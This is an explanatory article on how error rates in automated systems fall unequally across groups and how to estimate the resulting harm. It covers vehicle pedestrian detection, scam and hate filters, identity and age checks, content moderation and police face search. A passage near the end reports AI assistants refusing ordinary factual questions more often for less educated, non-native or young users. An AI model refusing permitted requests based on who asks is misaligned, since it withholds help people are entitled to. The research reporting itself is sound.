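The 44% miss rate is for single images, so it isn't the share of children a car would hit. A car's camera takes many images every second and tracking software combines them, so one good detection may be enough. If misses in successive images were independent, the average detector would miss a child five times in a row 1.6% of the time, and an adult 0.08% of the time. Both risks are much smaller than for a single image, but the child's is about 20 times the adult's instead of about twice. Misses are not independent, since a child half hidden behind a van stays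 half hidden, so the true risk of a long run of misses is higher for both. Radar can also pick up someone the camera misses.

A car must also detect a person early enough to stop, and an accuracy test would count late detections the same as early ones. At 40 km/h a car braking at full force needs at least 6.3 metres to stop, and at 60 km/h it needs about 14 metres. In night tests for *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), a report by the American motoring association AAA, a Toyota Camry travelling at 40 km/h began braking 12 to 14 metres from an adult dummy and always stopped in time. A Chevrolet Malibu twice began braking at about 7 metres and hit the dummy at 11 and 21 km/h.

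A self-driving car can also hit something it has detected. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) examined cases in which self-driving software chose a path that would have led to a collision in recorded traffic. One program had failed to detect the object in 21% of these cases and another in 13%. In most of the remaining cases, the software had detected the object but still chose a bad path.

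Equal detection doesn't guarantee equal safety. In a small experiment, *VLM-VPI* (2026) compared ways of controlling a car around children. A simple rule-based system missed 10 of 40 children and had 18 near-collisions. A newer system missed three and had ten near-collisions. Making the newer system more cautious around children reduced near-collisions to four, although it still missed three children. A carmaker could therefore reduce harm to children without improving the detector, provided the software can tell who is a child.

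### What cars on the road do

AAA tested four cars from model years 2024 and 2025 with five night runs each. The cars avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 runs, compared with none of 16 in AAA's 2019 tests of the same models. The Camry avoided it in all five runs, the Tesla Model 3 in four, the Honda Accord in two and the Malibu in one. AAA used only an adult dummy, so we can't tell from these tests whether the gap for children persists in cars on sale.

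Clothing can also create a gap in protection. When AAA dressed the dummy in the high-visibility clothing that road workers wear, the Accord did not react in any night run. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from IIHS, an American institute funded by insurers, reports that neither a Honda CR-V nor a Mazda CX-5 slowed for a dummy with reflective strips on its limbs, whatever the street lighting, although a Subaru Forester stopped in all but one of its runs. The CR-V had earned the institute's second-best night rating in a test with dark clothes. Road workers and emergency crews could be at more risk from some cars because they wear clothing that helps human drivers see them.

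IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022) compared real-world crash rates for the same car models with and without pedestrian braking, and found 27% fewer pedestrian crashes with it. The reduction was about a third in daylight and on lit roads at night, but there was none on unlit roads at night. MITRE (2025), which analysed 21.1 million crashes, found a smaller reduction of 9% in crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and others outside vehicles, with a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 14%. Automatic braking cut rear-end crashes between vehicles by 49%. This family of technology therefore protects people in cars far better than people on foot.

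MITRE found no difference by lighting, but its researchers say the study may have lacked the statistical power to detect one. MITRE's data also include cars up to model year 2023, while the 2022 study stopped at 2020, so some of the newer cars may have systems that work better at night.

An automatic braking system that works poorly in the dark protects some racial groups less than others, even if its software ignores skin tone. Smart Growth America's *Dangerous by Design 2026* (2026) puts the pedestrian death rate for Black Americans at 1.7 times the national average, and for Native Americans at 3.7 times. Sanders and Schneider, in *An exploration of pedestrian fatalities by race in the United States*, found that pedestrians killed in the dark were more likely to come from these two groups. Suppose braking prevents a third of crashes except on unlit roads, where it prevents none. If unlit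 roads account for 30% of one group's crashes and 50% of the crashes of a group in greater danger, the first group's crashes fall by 23% and the second's by only 17%.

### Filters for abuse and scams

Platforms seldom publish how often their content filters miss harmful posts in each language, so the best public evidence comes from random samples. For *HateDay* (2025), Manuel Tonneau and colleagues sampled posts in eight languages from all those on Twitter on one day in September 2022, and had people label the hate speech. Publicly available detection models did much worse on these posts than on the usual academic test sets, and worst in non-European languages. The platforms' own filters may do better, but outsiders can't check.

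Investment in safety systems has been uneven across countries. Internal documents leaked in 2021 showed that Facebook assigned 87% of its budget for classifying misinformation to the United States, which had fewer than a tenth of its users. Facebook replied that the figure left out its outside fact-checkers. New tools also tend to launch in English first. When Google launched AI scam detection in its Messages app in March 2025, it worked only in English and only in the United States, Britain and Canada, so it detected no scams for other users.

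Some of the same people also face more danger. Kleidermacher and colleagues describe how poor connections push people towards apps from untrustworthy sources, and how phones with little storage can fail to install security updates. Their survey of 2,000 people in each of eight countries found that 78% of smartphone users in Kenya and 77% in Nigeria used accessibility features, compared with 9% in Japan and 7% in Germany. Malware often works by persuading people to switch on accessibility services, which let an app read and control the screen. The figures probably overstate the risk, because the survey counted enlarging the text as using a feature. It also did not measure how much malware the filters missed in each country.

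The study also found that about 90% of users in Kenya and Nigeria often or always unlocked their phones with a fingerprint or face, about the same share as in Japan and Germany, although more than half of the Kenyan and Nigerian users had had a phone stolen. The researchers attribute this high use to years of work to put cheap sensors in cheaper phones.

A similar problem may affect organisations. In *When AI Algorithms Decide Who Gets Hacked Next*, Vakulov (2026) argues that security software learns mostly from companies that log everything, and so treats a small clinic that logs little as safe. Analysts then look at the clinic less and find fewer attacks there, much as the patrols in the urn model missed crime in places they didn't go. Vakulov gives no measurements, but suggests getting them by replaying the same attack against a well-monitored network and a poorly monitored one and comparing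 the responses.

Myanmar provides the clearest link between weak moderation and violence. In 2017 its army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Reuters reported that in early 2015 Facebook had only two reviewers who spoke Burmese. UN investigators concluded in 2018 that the platform had been useful to people spreading hatred, and Facebook accepted that it had not done enough to stop people from using it to incite offline violence. Because hatred also spread through other channels and the army had its own plans, nobody can say how many attacks better moderation would have prevented.

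Facebook also reported that its systems had found 63% of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar in the third quarter of 2018 before any user reported it, up from 13% in late 2017. That is real progress, but the figure isn't a false negative rate because it leaves out posts that neither the software nor users flagged. It could reach 100% while most of the hate speech stayed online.

### Estimating the missed protection

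The number of people a system fails to protect depends on three things:

**missed cases = exposure × base rate × false negative rate**

Exposure can mean messages, journeys or people. Suppose a phone company filters a million messages a year for each of two language groups. Group B receives twice as many scams as Group A, and the filter works less well in Group B's language.

| | Group A | Group B |
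|---|---|---|
| Messages | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Base rate of scams | 1% | 2% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 30% |
| Scams sent | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Scams blocked | 9,000 | 14,000 |
| Scams missed | 1,000 | 6,000 |

The filter misses three times as large a share of scams in B as in A, but six times as many scams. A company that compared only the miss rates would understate the gap in missed scams by half.

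The false negative rate is hard to measure. In group A, about one in 1,000 messages the filter lets through is a scam, so reviewers would have to read about 100,000 to find 100 missed scams. Victims' reports take less work to collect, but people who distrust the police or don't speak the official language may report less, which can make the least protected group look safe. Planting known scams in the traffic avoids both problems, as long as they resemble real ones.

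### When an imperfect system still beats none

The example also supports the main objection to this kind of criticism. Without the filter, B would have received 20,000 scams instead of 6,000. The filter blocks 14,000 scams for B and 9,000 for A, so switching it off for the sake of equality would hurt B more than A. If a system only adds protection and nobody changes their behaviour, every group is at least as safe as before. In that case, unequal miss rates are a reason to improve the system rather than withdraw it.

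A large overall reduction in injuries can guarantee that a smaller group benefits too. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's self-driving taxis had 93% fewer pedestrian injury crashes than human drivers over 220 million miles. Suppose human drivers would have injured 100 pedestrians over that distance, ten of them children. Waymo's cars would have injured seven, so even if all seven were children, fewer children would have been hurt. MITRE's 9% reduction gives no such guarantee, because 91 of the 100 pedestrians would still be injured, and all ten children could be among them.

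The guarantee also weakens for small groups. If wheelchair users made up two of the original 100, the cars could be more dangerous for them than human drivers are and still show a 93% reduction overall. The comparison is also limited to urban roads that the company had already mapped.

A system can perform well on average and still pose a specific danger to children. In November 2026, American regulators opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether a software fix had stopped Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its* notes that most of the reported incidents came after the fix. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions.

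Human drivers are a biased baseline too. Earlier research cited in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) found that Black pedestrians wait about 30% longer than White ones for drivers to let them cross. Software that yielded equally to everyone would reduce that gap, though the paper's tests indicate that cars run by language models can reproduce it.

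The objection fails when people rely on the system and drop other precautions. Suppose that without a filter, 5% of scams that arrive succeed, so A has 500 victims and B has 1,000. If people stay just as cautious once the filter is in place, the numbers fall to 50 and 300. Now suppose that people in both groups trust whatever gets through, and 20% of the scams the filter misses succeed. A has 200 victims, still fewer than before, but B has 1,200, more than it had without the filter.

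If reliance on the filter makes each missed scam four times as likely to succeed, the filter does net harm to any group for which it misses more than a quarter of scams. Scammers who can no longer reach A may also turn to B. If B received twice as many scams and reliance made each missed scam only twice as likely to succeed, B would again have 1,200 victims.

Cars don't attract more pedestrians to the roads where they detect people poorly, so displacement is less of a worry, but drivers may rely too much on the system. A driver who looks at a phone because the car brakes for pedestrians mostly endangers people on unlit roads. The 2022 crash study is somewhat reassuring because it compared real drivers, including careless ones, and found that cars with the system did no worse in the dark than cars without it. However, it covered cars from 2017 to 2020, and drivers may trust newer systems more.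 To find out, carmakers would have to record whether the driver was braking or looking away when the system failed, and researchers would need those records alongside the crash reports.

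## When security checks lock people out

A security check can also fail by turning away the person it should let in. When a phone doesn't recognise its owner's face, or a government website refuses a genuine driving licence, the user has to prove their identity. Most people just take another selfie, but others spend weeks trying, without access to their benefits, account or wages, and some of them give up.

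When a security check locks out a legitimate user, engineers record the error as a false rejection or a false negative. It does the same kind of harm as a false positive in a fraud screen, because in both cases the system treats an honest person as a suspect.

### What a rejection costs

Pa Edrisa Manjang, a Black courier in England, had to take selfies so Uber Eats could confirm he was the person using his account. In 2021 the company removed him from the app after the checks repeatedly failed to match his face. He brought a discrimination claim, which Uber paid to settle in 2024, so no tribunal decided whether the software was biased. Uber said people also reviewed such cases.

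What people can do after the software rejects them often matters more than the software itself. During the pandemic, many American states sent unemployment claimants to ID.me, a private identity-checking company. Claimants whom its software couldn't verify had to wait for a video call with an employee. Congressional investigators reported in 2022 that the average wait had exceeded four hours in 14 states.

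The harm to genuine users depends on three things:

**harm = genuine applicants × false rejection rate × cost of the fallback route**

Suppose 100,000 genuine claimants from each of two groups apply for a benefit, and a security check rejects 10% of group A and 14% of group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly rejected | 10,000 | 14,000 | 4,000 |
| Total delay if a 15-minute call settles it | 2,500 hours | 3,500 hours | 1,000 hours |
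| Total delay if an office appointment takes six weeks | 60,000 weeks | 84,000 weeks | 24,000 weeks |
| Claimants who give up on the appointment | 1,000 | 4,200 | 3,200 |

The gap between the groups' rejection rates is four percentage points throughout. With the quick call, group B spends an extra 1,000 hours. With the slow appointment, B's members go an extra 24,000 weeks without payment, so at $300 a week, $7.2 million is paid late. The last row is for a case where 10% of the rejected claimants in A give up and 30% in B, perhaps because B's members live further from an office. B then has 1.4 times as many rejections as A but 4.2 times as many people who lose the benefit altogether.

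A second attempt doesn't help if the cause of the first failure remains, such as an old licence photograph or a poor phone camera. Letting people try twice would cut B's rejection rate from 14% to 2% only if rejections were random.

Agencies have good reason to check identities. An impostor who claims a benefit in someone else's name can also lock out the real claimant, who then has to explain why the records show a payment. An agency that can't afford better software, or can't loosen its checks without allowing more fraud, can still reduce the harm by hiring people to answer calls from those who are locked out.

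### Rejection rates in remote identity checks

The best public measurements come from the General Services Administration (GSA), the US agency that runs Login.gov, a sign-in service for federal websites. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Between August 2023 and April 2024, 3,991 people used their own phones to photograph an identity document and take a selfie with each of five commercial products, in random order. The participants were genuine, so every rejection was an error.

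| Product (code name) | False rejections | Margin | Groups outside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | ±4.5 points | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | ±7.9 points | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | ±4.9 points | Asian American and Pacific Islander people (fewer rejections) |
| Dingo | 15.8% | ±5.5 points | Black people and people with the darkest skin (more rejections) |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | ±8.2 points | None |

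Dingo rejected more than 21.3% of Black participants, at least a third more than its average rejection rate. It also rejected more than 21.3% of participants who placed their skin at levels 7 to 10 on the ten-level Monk scale.

The researchers called a product inequitable only if a group's rejection rate fell outside the margin, which they set so that chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. This is a weak standard, because Badger could have rejected 7% of one group and 22% of another and still have passed, and Hedgehog passed while rejecting more than half of all participants. Three of the other products had rejection rates close to the upper limit for the group with the darkest skin, which had only 576 participants. That suggests a wider problem that the study was too small to confirm. But the same people tried every product, so a few participants with worn licences or badly lit rooms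 could have pushed up several rates at once.

The true rates could be higher, because the analysis left out people who abandoned the study. They could also be lower, because participants never learned whether they had passed and so had no reason to try again as a real user would. The researchers also point out that, among the alternatives, visiting an office is less convenient and a quiz about someone's birth date and social security number is easier for a fraudster to pass.

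A newer federal standard limits such gaps. *Position* (2026), a paper about age estimation, summarises the 2025 rules from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Face-matching software must wrongly reject fewer than 5% of genuine users, and no group's error rate may be more than 25% worse than the overall rate. Dingo's rate for Black participants was at least 35% worse than its average. This doesn't mean Dingo would break the rule, because the rule covers face matching and the study measured the whole process. The gap still matters to claimants, who have to get through the whole process.

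Much of the trouble may start before the software compares any faces. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that, in a 2025 test of seven document checkers for the US Department of Homeland Security, only one met the target for catching fakes, another met the target for accepting genuine documents, and none met both. Phone quality may matter too. GSA's *Equity Study reaches 4000 participants* lists among its open questions whether people with newer or more expensive phones get fewer false rejections. If they do, the check burdens poorer claimants more, whatever their skin colour.

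GSA had said it would keep facial recognition out of Login.gov because of equity concerns. But a 2023 watchdog report found that GSA officials had misled other agencies about whether the service met NIST's standards, and GSA has since been adding face matching, according to Nextgov's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024). GSA's *Administrator Ed Forst Marks First Year Under President Trump's Leadership* reports that major partner agencies now use face matching and that Login.gov blocks thousands of suspected fraud attempts a day. If Login.gov's error rates are similar to those in GSA's own study, some of the blocked attempts probably come from genuine claimants.

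### Spoof detection in face login

A thief could try to get past a face login by holding up a printed photograph, playing a video or wearing a mask. Spoof detection, also called a liveness check, looks for signs of this. It can mistakenly let an impostor in or reject a genuine user, and a stricter threshold lets in fewer impostors but rejects more genuine users.

In *Fairness in Face Presentation Attack Detection*, Fang and colleagues (2022) combined six public collections of real and spoofed faces and labelled the pictures by gender, hair, glasses, beard and makeup. They trained four detectors, one using an older method based on skin texture and three using deep learning. They compared groups by equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the detector accepts attacks as often as it rejects genuine users.

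All four detectors did worse on women. The oldest had an error rate of 17.7% for women and 11.1% for men, while the gap was less than one percentage point for each of the other three. But services usually set stricter thresholds than the ones used for these error rates. At thresholds that let through 0.5% to 1% of attacks, Kleidermacher and colleagues found that the rate of genuine users rejected differed by up to 6 percentage points between men and women, and by up to 30 percentage points between people with and without a fringe.

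These are the largest gaps, so a typical detector would have smaller ones. Still, a fringe has nothing to do with spoofing, so a detector shouldn't react to it. Training data explains some of this. When Fang and colleagues trained their best detector only on men, its error rate was 3.5% for women and 1.3% for men. They also pasted patches of one person's picture into another's during training, so that the detector couldn't rely on whose face it was. This reduced errors for both sexes in all three deep-learning detectors trained on men and women together.

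The study combined group differences in accepted attacks and in rejections into one fairness score, and did not directly test whether some groups face more accepted attacks. Kleidermacher and colleagues consider this an important gap, because a user can lose their account when an attack is accepted, while a rejection usually delays them.

Ntung, Tuyisenge and Ndibwile (2026), in *Architectural Bias in Face Presentation Attack Detection*, report both types of error by ethnic group. They used pictures of 1,607 people from a public collection and left all Central Asian faces out of the training data. Both detectors below use a transformer, a type of neural network.

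| Detector | Group | Attacks accepted | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network trained from scratch | African | 1.26% | 1.45% |
| | East Asian | 0.00% | 0.81% |
| | Central Asian | 0.07% | 2.04% |
| Larger network already trained on general images | African | 0.60% | 0.73% |
| | East Asian | 0.60% | 0.47% |
| | Central Asian | 0.00% | 2.89% |

The small network let in more impostors and turned away more genuine users among Africans than among East Asians. The larger network closed the gap in accepted attacks between these two groups. Overall accuracy barely reflected this difference, at 96.5% for the small network and 97.3% for the larger one. Neither detector was trained on Central Asian users, who were rejected most often. An older type of network rejected 10.4% of them. Restarting the small network's training could lower its accuracy to 92%, so its exact gaps between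 groups may not recur.

Lighting can matter more than the detector's training. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, tested nine commercial products on 634 volunteers with three recent phones. The vendors had set their products to reject 1% of genuine users, but the products rejected 4% on average in office lighting and 14% in near darkness. In near darkness, one product rejected 66% of genuine users on an iPhone 14 and 4% on a Samsung Galaxy S22. Only one of the nine stayed below 3% on every phone in every condition.

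Someone who signs in after a night shift may have more trouble than someone who signs in at a desk. Ntung and colleagues say that darker skin reflects 30% to 50% less light than lighter skin, so poor lighting probably also widens the gap by skin tone. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that a Homeland Security test found large differences between products, so an agency's choice of vendor can matter a great deal.

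### Age checks and the two ways they fail

Facial age estimation software is trained on photographs of people whose ages are known. It estimates a person's age from a selfie without needing to know who they are. Because the estimate can be off by several years, a website usually sets its threshold above the legal age and asks anyone whose estimate falls below it for a document or other proof of age.

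Suppose the minimum age is 16 and the threshold is an estimated age of 19. The estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years, and the software underestimates the ages of some groups and overestimates those of others.

| How the software reads the group | 15-year-olds let through | 20-year-olds asked for proof | 25-year-olds asked for proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly, on average | 9% | 37% | 2% |
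| Two years too young | 2% | 63% | 9% |
| Two years too old | 25% | 16% | 0.4% |

Bias in either direction harms somebody. If age-estimation software underestimates a group's ages, its adults have to show documents more often, but fewer of its children get through. If the software overestimates them, the adults have less trouble, but a quarter of the 15-year-olds get in. A vendor that publishes only the average size of its errors hides the direction of the bias, because an average error of two years could mean that the estimates are too high or too low.

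In 2024 NIST published its first test of age estimation in a decade, covering six algorithms. On visa photographs, the average error had fallen from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1. Errors were almost always larger for women's faces than for men's. They also differed by region of birth, which NIST used instead of skin tone, so a gap by skin tone is likely, though the test did not measure it directly.

Australia tested age checks before limiting social media accounts to people aged 16 and over. The trial's 2025 report concluded that the checks could work, but that age estimates based on faces were unreliable for people within two or three years of 16. It also found that these estimates were less accurate near the age limit for women and for people who were not White.

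Australia's age limit for social media accounts took effect on 10 December 2025. Platforms can be fined up to A$49.5 million if they don't take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts, and they may not accept only government documents as proof of age. The government said in January 2026 that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts.

Surveys since then show a much smaller effect. In March and April 2026, 42.1% of 803 children aged 10 to 15 told eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, that they had an account on at least one restricted platform. The figure before the limit was 52.4%, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts*. In the same survey, 81.5% had used a restricted platform in the previous four weeks. Another study, reported in *Australia's teen social media ban works on paper, less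 so in practice* (Stanciuc, 2026), found that 85% of 12- to 15-year-olds were still using social media six months after the limit began.

The account figure, which fell by about a fifth, is the better test of the age checks because children can watch videos on some platforms without signing in. It could still be misleading, because children who know the rules may not admit to having an account, and platforms had begun closing accounts during the baseline survey. The platforms have urged caution about the early data, according to iTnews' *Social media firms urge caution on early Australia under-16 ban data*.

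Bias in the software can explain little of this, because the platforms often didn't check ages at all. Testers who had helped design Australia's age-check regime opened 50 accounts, giving their age as 16. *Australia’s under-16 social media ban stumbles at the first age check* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that nine of the ten platforms never asked for proof. *Most Australian teens still active on social media despite ban* (The News International, 2026) also attributes the result to weak age verification. Tougher enforcement would close that gap, but it would also put many more people through facial age estimation, and many more 16- and 17-year-olds would then have to show documents.

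The surveys questioned children, so they don't measure how many older users lost an account or had to prove their age. Users who prove their age with a document also risk having it exposed. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said that a breach at a contractor might have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents. The users had sent them in to appeal against decisions about their age, so the breach put at risk people who were trying to correct a possible mistake.

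### Wrongly flagged speech

Content filters also lock people out, by removing their posts or suspending their accounts. The best-known evidence of bias in these filters is *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019), which found that people labelling tweets for training data were more likely to mark those in African American English as offensive. Models trained on those labels were up to twice as likely to call such tweets offensive as other tweets. Labellers marked fewer of the tweets as offensive when prompted to think about the writer's dialect or race, so the bias came partly from people misreading the dialect.

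In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), David Hartmann and colleagues audited five commercial moderation services, including those of OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The services often relied on words for a group, such as "black", to predict hate speech. They flagged too many harmless posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ people, including replies that argued against hatred and slurs that members of a group had reclaimed. They also missed hate speech that used coded language. Changing the threshold for flagging posts can't fix both errors, because a higher threshold would let through more harmless posts but also more coded abuse, often aimed at the same people.

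Platforms can now use large language models as moderators. These models handle context better but may be prejudiced against dialect. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models the same content in African American English and in standard English. The models linked the dialect to less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict its speakers in hypothetical trials. Training on human feedback made the models' open statements about Black people more positive but did not remove this hidden bias.

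AI assistants also turn people away when they refuse a request. Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2024) asked several models factual questions, with and without a short biography of the person asking. Claude 3 Opus refused about 11% of questions when the biography described a less educated, non-native English speaker, and 3.6% when there was no biography. Victoria Li and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3.5 was more likely to refuse requests for forbidden information when the user appeared to be young, female or Asian American.

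Companies have since replaced both models, so these figures don't describe today's assistants. Some differences are also reasonable, since an assistant should be more careful with a 13-year-old than with an adult. But the Claude 3 Opus experiment used ordinary factual questions, and poor English is no reason to withhold the answers. Few people in 2024 began a chat by describing themselves, but assistants that remember past conversations or read a user's email can now infer the same details, which makes the experiment more relevant.

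When an assistant refuses a question, the user can rephrase it or try another assistant within seconds, which is far quicker than the fallback for a rejected benefits claim. But the user has to suspect that something is wrong, and a polite refusal doesn't show that the assistant would have answered the same question from someone else.

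## What an impact assessment should contain

Trevis Williams spent about two days in custody and Angela Lipps more than five months because of the same kind of software mistake, so an impact assessment that covers only error rates can't predict how much harm a system will do. An assessment needs to cover all five stages from exposure to redress, because harm can arise or grow at each one.

*Assembling Accountability* (Moss, Watkins and colleagues, 2021), from the American research institute Data & Society, distinguishes an impact, which an organisation can measure, from a harm, which a person experiences. In hiring software, the impact might be a gap in error rates between men and women, while the harm is missing out on a job. Assessors should identify the harms first and then choose what to measure. If they start with the measurements, they will probably assess whatever the engineers already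 measure.

### The decision and the alternatives

An assessment should begin with the decision that the system informs and the purpose of that decision, because these determine what counts as an error and how much it matters. Writing down the purpose also helps people notice when the use has changed. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), guidance from a human rights organisation of 46 states, gives the example of an organisation that builds face recognition to check people's identity and later uses it to look for petty criminals at a concert. An error that would have made a customer retake a selfie might then lead a guard to pursue a concertgoer.

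The assessment should then compare the system with alternatives, including having no system, because otherwise it can only suggest improvements to a system that the organisation has already chosen. American environmental assessments already make such comparisons. According to Data & Society, when Anadarko Petroleum wanted to drill dozens of gas wells on federal land in Wyoming in 2014, its consultants compared the plan with a smaller one and with no drilling. For police face searches, the alternatives include a higher threshold, newer software, showing the picture to local officers, and ordinary detective work. All of these can lead to wrongful arrests or miss offenders, so it would be unfair to compare the software with a world in which nobody makes mistakes.

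The Council of Europe's "zero questions" include whether existing methods would work better, how much risk AI adds, whether the available data are good enough, and whether the organisation has the people and money to manage the risks. Data & Society warns that comparing a proposed system with the alternative can make the system harder to argue against, because it looks certain while the alternative is vague. Assessors can reduce this problem by stating how uncertain the promised benefits are.

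### Who is affected, and how often

An impact assessment should start by listing everyone the system may affect, because anyone left out then won't be counted later. People who are only in the database are the easiest to forget, even though they are the ones a false match harms in a retrospective search. *A Sociotechnical Audit* (Radiya-Dixit, 2022) examined three British police trials of facial recognition. In one, South Wales officers checked phone photographs against all the force's custody images, including those of people arrested but not convicted. Assessors should also list relatives, who may lose a home or an income, and the victims who suffer when a system misses an offender.

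For each group, the assessment should state how many people the system examines and how many are in the database. If the software makes errors equally often for everyone, these counts are the only warning that one group will receive more wrongful flags. (The Council of Europe uses "exposure" to mean the share of a group that a system adversely affects, so its figure already reflects errors and what officials do about them.)

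An assessment should also break down outcomes by demographic group. The Metropolitan Police published some demographic data from its live facial recognition trials of 2016 to 2019, but it did not record the demographics of the people officers stopped, searched or arrested as a result. This made it hard for outsiders to tell whether the trials had led to racial profiling.

### Error rates at the threshold in use

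Error rates are useful only if they are measured at the threshold and on the kind of images that staff use, and reported for sufficiently narrow groups. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of the police search software, the false positive identification rate at a threshold of 0.8 was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. If police searched for Black women and Black men in proportion to their arrests, the average rate for Black people would be about 1.4%. An assessment that gave only this average would not show that the rate for Black women was seven times as high.

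The assessment should also state how uncertain its estimates are. The range for Black women runs from about 5% to 15%, and halving it would take about 240 volunteers instead of the 60 who took part. When a group is this small, assessors shouldn't take the lack of a statistically significant gap as evidence that the system treats everyone alike.

An assessment should also consider whether the system was tested in conditions like those in which it is used. Radiya-Dixit criticises the Metropolitan Police for repeatedly citing an American evaluation that used high-quality standard photographs, although its own cameras filmed passers-by in the street.

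### What officials do with a flag

An assessment should next measure how often officials act on a false flag. Standard tests offer little help, since only about a quarter of the 791 ethics measures that Rismani and colleagues collected cover how people interact with a system's output.

Early British trials of live facial recognition produced rare figures on accuracy before and after human review. In South Wales, 24% of the software's matches were correct, compared with 69% of the matches that officers accepted and then checked by approaching the person. In London, the figures were 19% and 36%. Human review helped in both places, but most of the people London officers approached had still been misidentified.

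These percentages also give a rough estimate of the share of false flags that officers acted on. In South Wales, 24 of every 100 matches were correct. Those 24 were 69% of the people officers approached, so officers approached about 35 people, including about 11 wrong ones. They therefore acted on about 11 of the 76 false matches, or 14%. The same calculation for London gives 34 of 81, or 42%. The true shares could be higher, because some of the matches counted as false may have been correct but officers lost the person in the crowd.

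Both forces could have said that an officer reviewed every match, yet one acted on false matches three times as often as the other. A force could get a similar figure for retrospective searches by mixing in test searches for volunteers who are not in the database and counting how many of the false candidates its operators pass to investigators.

### Estimating the harm to a group

These quantities can be combined to estimate the harm from false positives for each group:

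**H = n × (1−m) × e × a × c**

Here n is the number of searches for members of the group and m is the share of those searches with a true match, so n × (1−m) is the number of searches in which any result is wrong. The false positive rate is e, a is the share of false flags that officials act on, and c is the average severity of the resulting harm. If c is 1, H is the number of people harmed. If c is the average number of days in custody, H is the total days in custody.

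In the earlier example, 10,000 searches for people not in the database returned about 55 false candidate lists at a threshold of 0.8. Police don't publish how many such lists they act on, so the table uses two assumed values.

| Group searched for | False candidate lists | People harmed if police act on 1% (assumed) | People harmed if police act on 20% (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian men | 38 | 0.4 | 7.7 |
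| Black women | 10 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Black men | 3 | 0.03 | 0.7 |
| Asian women | 2 | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| White women | 1 | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| White men | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | about 55 | about 0.6 | about 11 |

The software, threshold and searches are the same in both cases, but the estimates differ twentyfold because of a figure that police seldom record. Sampling error in the laboratory test matters less, since it leaves the number of false lists between about 20 and 90. A force that wants to know how much harm its searches do would therefore probably learn more from recording what happens after false matches than from another laboratory test.

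Police may also act on a larger share of false listings for one group than for another. If two groups received the same number of false listings, and officers acted on 5% of them for one group and 20% for the other, the second group would suffer four times as much harm from police action.

Assessors should check the estimate against operational data. British police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and about 216,000 of them returned a possible match. If half the searches had a true match (an assumption) and the software found 99% of them, those would account for about 144,000 of the results, and the other 71,000 or so would contain only the wrong people. The false positive rate would then be about 49%, compared with 0.55% in the example above. If 70% of searches had a true match, the rate would still be about 16%. The estimate of 55 is therefore more likely too low than too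 high. Police also need to measure the share of searches with a true match.

### Missed protection and other harms outside the formula

The people whom a system fails to protect need a separate term, which multiplies the number of missed cases by the average harm from a miss, d:

**M = n × m × f × d**

Here f is the false negative rate. An assessment should keep the two estimates separate because different people bear the harm, and preventing a burglary does not compensate a man who was wrongly arrested.

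Suppose police run another 10,000 searches, this time for people who are in the database. In the laboratory's test, the software missed about 100 true matches per 10,000 searches at a threshold of 0.8 and about 810 at 0.9. Raising the threshold would therefore remove all 55 false lists but lose about 710 correct identifications. If police act on 1% of false lists, the change spares about 0.6 people from harm, and if they act on 20%, it spares 11. The case for the higher threshold is twenty times stronger in the second situation. (The comparison is rough, because the misses come from a test with equal numbers in each group. A lost identification is also not always an unsolved crime.)

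If the people a system misses would have been no safer without it, M measures the protection a better system could have given them rather than harm the system caused.

Neither formula covers the harm a system does when it works as intended. Data & Society calls this the "specification dilemma". South Wales Police used live cameras at a peaceful protest against the arms trade. Such cameras could discourage people from attending protests even if every match were correct. H would then be zero, so the assessors would have to describe the harm in words.

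### Severity, consultation and redress

The Council of Europe divides severity into three parts: how serious the harm is, how many people it affects and for how long, and whether anyone can reverse it. Reversibility needs its own entry because it determines how much a later correction helps. A benefits agency can repay a suspended payment with interest, but it can't easily restore a lost home. An organisation that ignores reversibility may tolerate a high error rate because it plans to correct its mistakes, and then be unable to correct the worst ones.

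People who have suffered the harm usually know most about its severity, so consulting them provides information that no software test can. An agency's records, for example, show a suspended payment but not the missed rent that followed. Consultation has to happen early enough to affect the choice of system. Data & Society warns that organisations may consult only because they have to, and that taking part takes time, for which people should sometimes be paid. In the South Wales phone trial, the police force consulted neither the public nor civil society groups, according to Radiya-Dixit. The Council of Europe wants assessors to consider how their own backgrounds limit whom they think of consulting.

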